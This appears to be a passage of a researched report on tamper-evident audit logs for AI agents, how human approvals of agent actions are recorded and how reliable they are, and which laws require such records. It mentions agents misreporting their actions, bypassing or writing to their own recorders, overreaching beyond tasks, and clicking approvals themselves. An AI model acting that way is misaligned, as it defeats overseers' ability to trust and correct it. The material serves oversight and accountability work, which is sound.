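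Each time the log doubles in size, the proof that it contains a given entry grows by one hash. For a log of about a million (2²⁰) entries, the proof is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256's 32-byte hashes. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, tried this approach on a log of 80 million events. Their prototype's proof took 3 kilobytes, whereas a plain hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

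Crosby and Wallach also showed how to prove that entries have only been added to the end of a log. Suppose an auditor has the log's tree heads from Monday and Friday. The log's keeper supplies a small set of hashes, from which the auditor recomputes both tree heads. If the results match the ones the auditor already has, all of Monday's entries were still in the log on Friday, unaltered and in the same order.

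The proofs protect the record only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that a keeper who knows nobody will check an entry can alter it without being caught. The keeper could also maintain two versions of the log and show one to the auditor and the other to the supplier. Each version would pass every check on its own, so the auditor and the supplier have to compare tree heads.

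Certificate Transparency applied these ideas to the certificates that web browsers use to recognise genuine websites. It keeps public logs of these certificates and protects billions of them, according to *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026). It also depends on outsiders comparing what they each receive from the logs.

An outside witness can be any party that stores the tree heads and will produce them later. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) compare several arrangements: the log's keeper can sign each tree head and deliver it to the other parties, publish it in a shared transparency log, have a timestamping service certify it, or write it to a public blockchain. They argue that only the blockchain lets parties verify a record without first agreeing on whom to trust, but accept that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when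 the parties have an agreed auditor. A hospital and its regular supplier already have a contract and could name a witness in it, so a blockchain seems more useful for disputes between strangers.

### Three systems from 2026

In the past year, three groups have built such logs for AI agents and measured the results. The delays they report cover different amounts of work, so the table doesn't rank them.

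| System | Work included in the delay | Median delay per action | Attacks on the log tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, Nian and colleagues | Inspecting the action, applying rules, a network round trip, recording | 8.3 ms | None reported |
| PunkGo, Zhang | Checking permission and budget, saving the entry, updating the tree | 0.7 to 1.3 ms | One edited entry |
| Agent Flight Recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues | Building and saving the entry | 0.048 ms, against 0.020 ms for plain logging | Edits, deletions, reordering, conflicting versions |

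Aegis checks an agent's tool calls before they run. It allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. When Nian and colleagues tested it, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless actions (1.2%). The results suggest that checking actions in advance is practical, since the check adds little to the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. However, the attacks targeted the agent, for example through planted instructions, rather than the log, so the test provides little evidence of how well the records would survive tampering. Nian and colleagues built Aegis themselves and say that independent replication would strengthen their case.

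One scale for grading log protection has four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained, and signed. Aegis reaches the top level. The scale has no separate level for an outside witness, so a company that held its own signing key could get the highest grade and still rewrite its log.

PunkGo is designed for agents on a person's own computer, where no cloud company keeps a log. Agents submit their actions to a small trusted program, and only that program can add to the Merkle tree. It handled about 400 actions a second, which is plenty for one person's agents. With 10,000 entries in the tree, a proof that a given entry was among them contained 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. Producing the proof took 19 milliseconds because the program first loads every stored hash, and for a related reason Zhang had to abandon a test with 100,000 entries.

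To test whether tampering would be detected, Zhang bypassed the program and edited one of five entries directly in storage. The proof for that entry then failed, as it should. Zhang also used a separate verifier to check ten membership proofs and one proof that entries had only been added to the log, and all passed. PunkGo has no defence against someone with full administrative control of the computer, who could stop the program and rebuild the whole tree. On a personal computer, that person is normally the owner. The log therefore protects owners from their agents, but without an outside witness it would be weak evidence for an owner in a dispute with someone else.

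Agent Flight Recorder had the most thorough tests of its log. It chains the entries, groups them into Merkle trees of 100 and writes a 32-byte value for each group to a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two, and added the protections one at a time:

- Plain logging caught nothing.
- The hash chain caught all the reordering and nine out of ten edits and deletions. The one it missed each time was the final entry, which has no later link to expose a change.
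- Adding Merkle trees caught every edit and deletion, because the software had stored each entry's hash when it closed the group.
- Only the blockchain step caught a second, conflicting version of the log.

The protections and more detailed records together add about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event, less than the abstract's figures of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Those figures are presented in the abstract as additions, but in the paper's measurements they are totals that include the 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes needed for plain logging. For a million events, the extra storage is 240 megabytes. Closing a group takes longer, roughly 30 milliseconds, but the agent doesn't have to wait for it.

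Writing to the blockchain less often saves money but leaves more entries unprotected between writes. At one event per second, writing in groups of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of entries with no outside record to check them against. For groups of that size, Bindschaedler and colleagues project a cost per 100,000 events of $2.30 on a low-fee network built on Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Groups of ten would shorten the gap to ten seconds and raise the low-fee cost to $22.95.

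Most of these results come from simulated agents. The exception was a speed test that replayed 38 events from a real coding agent and measured an added delay of about 14 microseconds. The group didn't test signed tree heads or timestamping services, so the paper can't show how much better a blockchain performs than cheaper witnesses. The blockchain also holds only hashes. If the hospital lost the orders themselves, the hashes would prove that a log had existed but could not restore its contents.

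### False entries, stolen keys and agents that write their own logs

A log can be perfectly protected from alteration and still contain entries that were false when written. If the ordering agent reports that it bought gloves when it bought pumps, the logging software will hash, sign and preserve the false entry. Zhang acknowledges that PunkGo records what agents claim to have done. PunkGo checks that an entry has the right form but not that the files it refers to exist. Such a log still has some value because it preserves who claimed what and when, and an investigator can compare the claim with other evidence. An entry from the system that carried out the action, such as the ordering software, is better than one based on the agent's account.

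A stolen signing key lets the thief produce entries that look genuine. Changing the signing key over time protects entries made before the theft, as do tree heads that a witness already holds. Entries made afterwards are unreliable until the organisation discovers the theft and replaces the key. Ma and Tsudik note that a remote server or a secure hardware component can help by renewing the keys. Recording when each key came into use and was withdrawn also helps investigators work out which entries to doubt.

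An agent that can write to its own log is a similar problem, since the log then depends on the good behaviour of the system it is supposed to check. The general safeguard is to separate the recorder from the agent. The recorder should run under an account the agent cannot use, hold keys the agent cannot read, and send entries to another machine as soon as it writes them. Schneier and Kelsey remark that their scheme would be unnecessary with a fast and reliable connection to a trusted machine, because the logging machine could send each entry there at once. Such connections are much more common now than in the 1990s, and for many organisations a second machine under different control may be a bigger improvement than more elaborate cryptography.

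### Finding actions that were never logged

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries, and it is complete if every action that should have an entry has one. A log can have integrity without being complete, and hashes can't reveal an action that never produced an entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. If an action bypasses the recorder, the log will still look intact.

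Designers also deliberately leave some events out of the log. In Zhang's tests, PunkGo refused five actions outside an agent's permissions and, by design, logged none of them. The hospital would probably want those entries. Five failed attempts by an agent to order infusion pumps would be a near miss, and the refusals might be the only warning before an attempt succeeded. Zhang says logging refusals could be an optional extension.

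Missing entries are also ambiguous. Suppose the hospital requires approval for orders above €1,000 and the log contains no approval for the €4,800 order. Either nobody approved it, or somebody did and the software failed to record it. Nian and colleagues call a rule undecidable when the record lacks a field needed to check it, and suggest logs may need markers for the start and end of each stage. An entry showing that the approval stage opened and closed without an answer would show that nobody had approved the order.

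Sequence numbers make some gaps visible. If the entries run 41, 42, 44, entry 43 is missing. But if the recorder numbers entries as they arrive, an action that never reached it leaves no gap. It is more useful for the software that releases an order to number it first and send the number with the order. The supplier would then have number 43 even if the hospital's log did not. Opening and closing entries also help reveal missing records. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine notifies the trusted machine when it starts a log, so people could notice if the whole file disappeared, and a closing entry marks where the log ends.

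The best check on completeness is usually a record that someone else keeps. The hospital's log and the suppliers' logs should contain the same orders, and the differences between them are informative:

| Hospital's log | Supplier's log | What an investigator should consider |
|---|---|---|
| Order for €4,800 | Order for €4,800 | The two records agree |
| Order for €1,800 | Order for €4,800 | Someone changed an entry, or one system recorded the amount wrongly |
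| No entry | Order for €3,000 | The order bypassed the hospital's recorder, or someone removed the entry |
| Order for €600 | No entry | The order never arrived, or the hospital's entry is false |

The comparison is more reliable if each side keeps a tamper-evident log, because neither can then change its record unnoticed after seeing the other's. It also needs a shared identifier, such as the trace identifier in Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft, and somebody has to run it regularly. A nightly check would find the missing €3,000 order by the next morning, but a check that waits for a complaint might never happen. Nian and colleagues list a harder case as an open problem, in which several organisations each hold part of the record and want to reach a joint finding without any of them seeing all of it.

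Many actions involve no outside party, so if an agent deletes a file on the hospital's own server, no supplier has a matching record. Zhang suggests comparing the agent's log with the operating system's own trace of what programs did, but the trace consists of thousands of small operations, and matching them to something like "the agent edited the stock list" is an unsolved research problem. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. An auditor could then confirm that the approved recorder was running without relying on the hospital's word. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this to future work and expect it to make the recorder harder, but not impossible, to bypass.

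## What a logged approval proves about human judgement

Suppose the hospital's log is complete, nobody has altered it, and the entry for the two infusion pumps reads "approved, 10:42, clerk-17". People could use that entry to support three different claims:

- The account clerk-17 approved the order.
- The clerk approved the order, rather than somebody or something else using the account.
- The clerk understood the order and could have refused it.

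Signatures and hash chains help show only that the approval came from the clerk's account. Colleagues share logins, people leave screens unlocked, and an agent working in the clerk's browser might press the confirmation button itself. To link the click to the clerk, the hospital needs other evidence, such as a fingerprint check on the clerk's phone at 10:42.

The hardest claim to support is that the approver understood the action, which is usually what people have in mind when they ask for human oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which requires that people can follow a system's behaviour back to a human who understood it and could influence it. A clerk who read the screen but expected a reprimand for holding up orders would only half meet that condition.

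### The Post Office and the Horizon records

In the Post Office scandal, British courts convicted people largely because computer records seemed to prove what they had done. The records came from Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and ran for Post Office branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible, and often prosecuted them for theft, fraud or false accounting. BCS, the professional body for computing, counts more than 900 prosecutions between 1999 and 2015, while the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gives a similar number for convictions.

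The case against a subpostmaster depended on Horizon's figures being right and on nobody outside the branch having changed them. The High Court rejected both assumptions in *Bates v Post Office* in December 2019. Mr Justice Fraser found that software faults had caused shortfalls in branch accounts many times. He also found that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete branch data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

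In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office's failures to investigate Horizon and disclose its problems made the prosecutions an affront to the conscience of the court. An Act of Parliament then quashed convictions en masse on 24 May 2024.

The subpostmasters needed records of remote access and known faults held by the Post Office and its supplier. A hospital clerk accused of approving the pump order would be in a similar position if an administrator could act through the clerk's account. The log of administrators' actions is therefore part of the evidence about who approved an order.

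English law made the subpostmasters' position worse. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office wanted the rule repealed, and afterwards courts presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. This presumption does not establish who used the computer, but once a court accepted that Horizon was right, the subpostmaster was the obvious explanation for missing money.

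Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports Paul Marshall's criticism that the presumption wrongly assumes most computer errors are either visible to the operator or caused by what the operator typed. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the rule in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). According to the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*, the ministry worried that making prosecutors prove every device reliable could slow cases down. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* later described an amendment proposed in the House of Lords and a minister's assurance that work was under way, though the presumption was still law at that point.

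### How people answer an agent's requests

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from having to approve request after request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a higher figure of 97%.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. A more useful measure is how often people approve requests they should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor measure this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after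 50 or more prompts.

These were paid testers in a test environment, with none of their own work at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at their jobs. Anthropic also published the result to support adding auto mode, an automatic check that replaces most of the prompts in its product. Still, approval fatigue would produce this kind of drop within sessions.

Many users stop answering approval prompts altogether. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an earlier Anthropic study, which found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions behind them. This could be growing trust as much as fatigue, but either way an experienced user's log is likely to contain fewer human decisions.

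Self-reports are more flattering. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests, allowing more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so an average acceptance rate may hide closer review of riskier requests.

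### When an approval is informative

An approval provides information only if reviewers approve good and bad requests at different rates. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and a reviewer approves 93% regardless of content. The log will then contain valid human approvals for about 921 harmless requests and 9 harmful ones.

More generally, if the reviewer approves a share *g* of harmless requests and a share *b* of harmful ones, then:

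```
harmful share of approved requests = 10b / (10b + 990g)
```

When *b* equals *g*, they cancel and the answer is 1%, the same as the share of harmful requests before review. An auditor would therefore learn nothing from an approval about whether the request was harmful.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had participants from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 94.1% of the necessary ones and 40.3% of the others.

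The table applies these rates to the 1,000 requests. Anthropic didn't report how often its testers approved harmless prompts, so the 97% in the middle row comes from ordinary use.

| Reviewers | Harmless approved, of 990 | Harmful approved, of 10 | Harmful share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve 93% regardless of content | 921 | 9.3 | 1.0% |
| Anthropic's testers | 960 | 8.6 | 0.9% |
| Yan's participants | 932 | 4.0 | 0.4% |

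On Yan's figures, an approval cuts the chance that a request was harmful by more than half. I expect real reviewers to do worse, because seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach and people presumably watch more closely when bad requests are common. But going beyond the task isn't always harmful. Thirty of the 34 people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and probably many of them were happy with it. In such cases the approval is a new permission, and an investigator would be wrong to treat it as a lapse.

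### Careful review that still misses the error

Even attentive people can defer to a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them, and notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task. When an AI system gave wrong advice on easy items, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public. The gap might be due to training or to the kind of person who becomes a cadet.

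Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people reviewing an agent's finished work. Thirty-six participants used a coding agent on six short tasks, two of which contained a planted defect that the supplied checks did not catch. They were told that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants resolved the defect in 28 of the 71 cases with usable results. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

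This is a problem for any scheme that asks the approver to tick a box marked "I have reviewed this", because most of these participants would have ticked it sincerely.

### Who absorbs the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over it. Elish compares this operator to the crumple zone that absorbs the force of a car crash, except that the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it rather than a driver. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the design that had shaped them.

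An approval log could make it easier to blame the clerk who approved an AI agent's action. The entry "approved, clerk-17" identifies one person, while the decision to give the agent a £50,000 account may not appear in any log. But a fuller record can also protect the clerk. If it shows that the screen displayed only "Confirm order?", the clerk can reasonably reply that they had too little information to judge the order.

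Ben Green objects to the oversight rules themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies assign to them. He also argues that the policies legitimise faulty or controversial systems, because an agency can point to the human in the process instead of defending the system. Yan's results offer some support. A group that set standing rules in advance blocked less overreach than those who decided on every action, yet participants in every group reported a high degree of control.

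This doesn't mean governments should drop human review, and Green doesn't propose simply removing people. He wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it. Before letting the agent place any orders, the hospital would have to measure whether clerks catch bad ones.

### Getting more evidence from an approval

Recording how long the confirmation screen was open adds some evidence to a stored copy of the screen, mostly by helping to show when someone did not read it. Two seconds on a 40-line order is good evidence that nobody read it, but five minutes doesn't show that the clerk did, because they may have left the desk. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on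 fixing the defect, so the difference overstates what can be learned from reading time alone. Where participants looked was not a reliable guide to whether they resolved the defect.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that fail to rise as the agent's actions become more complex. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people adapt to whatever an employer measures. For example, a clerk who knows that approvals under ten seconds trigger a warning can wait that long before approving.

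*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that people cannot approve every step of a long task. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen according to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. Anthropic's figures give some reason to hope that people judge more carefully when approvals are fewer and weightier, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests. However, users may reject plans because they want to improve them, without having spotted any danger.

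People who see fewer prompts don't necessarily review them more carefully. Participants in Yan's standing-rules group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was already at work. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 with a click, and 15 ran automatically under a rule.

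Software can take over some of the routine checking. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the company's test. The published overlaps imply that 110 of the 116 commands it missed also got past the tester, so the testers' refusals would have added only six to the total blocked. Auto mode did worse on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, missing 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the software identified the danger but misclassified the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

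EU law already requires a second approver for certain biometric identifications. If two reviewers each approved 40.3% of harmful requests independently, both would approve about 16%, so fewer than two of the ten harmful requests would get through. Requiring both approvals would also cause delay and more refusals of harmless requests, about 113 of the 990 instead of 58. The reviewers may not be independent, though, because a second reviewer who can see the first approval may treat it as the answer. The software should therefore collect both decisions before revealing either. Mitchell and colleagues also want the reviewer to be someone who doesn't benefit from the approval.

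An organisation can estimate *b*, the share of harmful requests that a reviewer approves, by planting test requests that it knows are harmful. An ordinary log isn't enough, because nobody knows in advance which real requests are harmful. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in the agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, different duties or retraining. A few tests give only a rough estimate: a reviewer who caught 15 out of 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere between 53% and 89%. The log must mark tests as tests, and the software must not carry out a test request that a reviewer approves.

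Tests might sharpen attention too, but perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though these numbers are small.

Records should name whoever adopted a standing permission and whoever chose the setting that determines whether anyone is asked. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans began in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. An entry reading "approved" may therefore refer to a decision made by software under a default chosen by the provider. The record should identify the software and its version, and state whether the user, the administrator or the provider switched it on.

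## Laws that already require a record of who decided

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest law that requires AI systems to keep logs, but its logging rules cover only high-risk systems. These include AI for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices and lifts.

The Dublin hospital's ordering agent would probably fall outside these rules. Buying ward supplies isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and it isn't a safety function. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that software intended solely for purposes such as service efficiency, automation or convenience has no safety function. If so, the Act wouldn't require the hospital to keep any of the logs described below.

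### What the AI Act requires in a log

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* gives three purposes for these logs: identifying situations where the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. For most systems, the article doesn't specify which events to record, so the provider must work out which ones serve these purposes.

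Article 19 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control, so a deployer may have very little to keep if the system runs entirely on its provider's servers.

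The EU AI Act doesn't require most high-risk systems to record who approved a decision. If an employer uses AI to rank 200 job applicants, the log might show when the system ran and which version produced the ranking. Article 12 doesn't expressly require the log to name the manager who accepted the ranking and turned down 190 people. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the employer can do that without recording what they decided about each applicant.

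Some commentators think the Act requires more. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many failures come from confused delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly argues that deployers need more than an organisational chart to prove oversight. It calls for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

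This is good advice, and an employer who followed it could defend a decision much more easily, but it is less convincing as a reading of Article 12. The article requires the log to identify people for only one type of system, and the drafters could have written the same requirement for every type.

### Two people for a biometric match

That one type is remote biometric identification, which compares people's faces or other physical features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. Article 14(5) bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12(3) then sets a minimum for the log:

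- the start and end of each use, with date and time
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The recital behind this rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that the two people may come from the same organisation and may include the person operating the system. The list in Article 12(3) doesn't mention what each person concluded, when, or whether one had already seen the other's answer. A log with two names and no separate decisions would seem to comply, but it would be weak evidence that the checks were separate.

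Article 14(5) also exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person check where the check would be disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

When police search recorded footage for a particular suspect, Article 26 requires them to request authorisation, either beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They do not need authorisation for an initial search to identify a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. They must document every use in the police file and show that documentation to regulators on request. This is much closer to an authorisation record than anything in Article 12, because it links a search to an outside decision and to a specific offence.

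If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search. The file would presumably still show that a search took place, but an investigator might no longer be able to find out whose face the police had looked for. Deleting the data is probably right for the person concerned, but it makes an improper search harder to reconstruct.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

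None of the logging duties above applies yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus also took machinery out of the main product regime. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements, including on logs, to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

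The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, so an employer could go on using an old hiring tool without Article 12 logs for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

The European Parliament and Council partly blame the delay on late technical standards, which are supposed to turn Article 12's purposes into engineering requirements. The European draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, went out for comment in May 2026 and is listed for publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties apply. It builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which had reached its final draft by June (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). In July, Luxembourg's official standards portal still listed both as under development (Portail Qualité, *AI Act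 and Standardization*, 2026).

The European draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, well enough to verify that it was the approved version and stayed within its intended purpose. This definition covers the system rather than the people involved. The draft's contents page lists a clause on the people who review results, but only under remote biometric identification. The draft counts damage to property as harm only if it can lead to injury or interfere with fundamental rights, so even if the hospital's agent were high-risk, a €2,800 overspend would be unlikely to count as harm.

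Two details in the draft are more promising. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't happen, which would let a provider log an approval that never came. And where harm is irreversible, the draft requires logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months.

Logs under the international draft come a little closer to identifying the people involved. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, describes a version in which interventions by users or operators trigger a log entry that includes user IDs "where privacy permits". The draft doesn't impose a fixed format, so an investigator could struggle to combine logs from two compliant systems.

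Following a standard is voluntary, but there is a strong incentive to do so. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the Commission finds that a European standard accurately reflects the Act, it can list the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and regulators then presume that systems built to it comply. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European standards bodies involved, decided that AI standards could skip their final vote after a successful comment round, with any comments left for the next version. Anyone who wants the logging standard to require logs that identify approvers may therefore be too late for the first edition.

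### Securities: a person or an algorithm

Financial regulators dealt with a similar problem years before AI agents, because algorithms were already placing trades. Since January 2018, EU investment firms have had to identify the person or algorithm in the firm responsible for each investment decision and the one responsible for executing it. They do this in a transaction report, which they send to their regulator by the end of the working day after the trade. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/590 sets out the report's 65 fields, including field 57 for the investment decision and field 59 for its execution.

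| What happened | Field 57: investment decision | Field 59: execution |
|---|---|---|
| A fund manager chose the shares and an algorithm traded them | The manager's national identification code | The algorithm's label |
| An algorithm chose the shares and a trader bought them | The algorithm's label | The trader's national identification code |
| A client chose the shares and an algorithm traded them | Empty, because nobody in the firm decided | The algorithm's label |

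The firm must give each algorithm a label unique to that code or strategy and never reuse it for another. If several people took part in a decision, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. That rule would help with the agent in a team's chat channel, where a nurse and a manager both add to an order, because the hospital would have to decide beforehand whose instruction counted.

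A report that names an algorithm still doesn't identify the person who let it trade. A companion regulation, 2017/589, partly addresses this by requiring the firm to record when each material change to its trading software happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. A regulator can then trace a trade to the algorithm, and the algorithm to the person who approved its latest version. This seems a better model for AI agents than asking for a human name on every action, since an agent may act thousands of times under a single permission.

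Both regulations bind firms directly, and firms must keep their order and transaction data for five years. The European Securities and Markets Authority began a review in June 2025 to simplify transaction reporting, so the list of fields may change.

### Medicines: what the signature means

A log entry that reads "approved" can mean that someone glanced at a screen, checked the figures or accepted responsibility for the result. US rules on electronic records in medicine, known as 21 CFR Part 11, have dealt with this ambiguity since 1997. Every signed electronic record must show:

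- the signer's printed name
- the date and time of signing
- the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship

Companies must also link each signature to its record so that nobody can easily move it to another. A signature without biometrics needs at least two components, such as a user name and a password, and the company must run the system so that misusing someone's signature would take at least two people working together. Companies also need written policies that hold people accountable for what they sign. A separate audit trail records when operators create, change or delete entries, and a change must not obscure the earlier entry.

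For the infusion pumps, the entry "approved, 10:42, clerk-17" would have to be replaced with one giving the clerk's name, the time and what the entry meant. If the stated meaning were "review", the hospital couldn't treat the entry as permission to buy the pumps. Even with these details, the entry would be poor evidence of whether the clerk had understood the order.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, sets out who has to sign in rules other than Part 11. For example, one person must prepare and sign the master production record for a drug, and a second must independently check and sign it. Part 11 is binding where such rules require a record and the company keeps it electronically. It is somewhat weaker in practice, because the FDA announced in 2003 that it would use discretion in enforcing several parts, including the audit trail but not the signature requirements.

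European regulators are considering stricter limits on the AI itself. In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on a new AI annex to its rules on manufacturing medicines. Under the draft, companies should not use generative AI in critical manufacturing applications.

### Cars: whether the system or the driver was in control

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and brake for the driver on motorway-type roads. Each car with such a system needs a recorder that makes an entry when:

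- the system switches on
- the driver switches it off or overrides it, with the means used
- the system asks the driver to take over, with the reason
- the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends
- the system begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, because the driver hasn't taken over
- the car detects a collision, or the system or vehicle has a severe failure

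An entry consists of the type of event, the reason where relevant, the date, and the time to the second. An investigator must also be able to identify the software version in use at that moment. Times need to be accurate only to within a second, which may be too coarse to match an entry with traffic camera footage of a sudden crash.

The recorder stores the car's request for the driver to take over separately from the driver's response. If the car issued the request at 12:59:40 and the driver took the wheel at 12:59:49, the entries show that the handover was incomplete for nine seconds. Logs of AI agents could also record the request and the answer separately when an agent asks for approval and carries on working, since who was responsible in between may depend on which of the two times is used.

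None of these entries names the driver. The record can show that a person rather than the system was driving, but police have to find out who that person was by other means. This is usually manageable for a car, because only one person can sit in the driver's seat, but the same omission would be serious for an AI agent that a whole department can instruct.

The regulation binds manufacturers that seek approval under it, in countries that apply it. The United States is not a party to the underlying agreement. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and amendments in force since 2023 allow speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes. A broader UN regulation on automated driving was due for a vote in June 2026.

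### Commitments on military force

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. States have made many commitments to human responsibility for the use of force, but these commitments are much less specific than the rules for shares or cars.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. In 2019 its parties endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under these principles, humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use the weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and armed forces should operate them within a responsible chain of human command. NATO adopted traceability as one of its principles for AI in 2021. A US-led political declaration of 2023 calls for military AI with design and documentation that defence personnel can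 audit. The guiding principles, the NATO principles and the declaration are not legally binding, and none of them specifies what a record should contain.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which is binding within the department, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The laws of war bind every state and can make commanders criminally liable for what their forces do, but they don't require a log showing who authorised a strike, on what information and within what limits. A court would therefore depend on whatever the armed forces chose to record and were willing to disclose.

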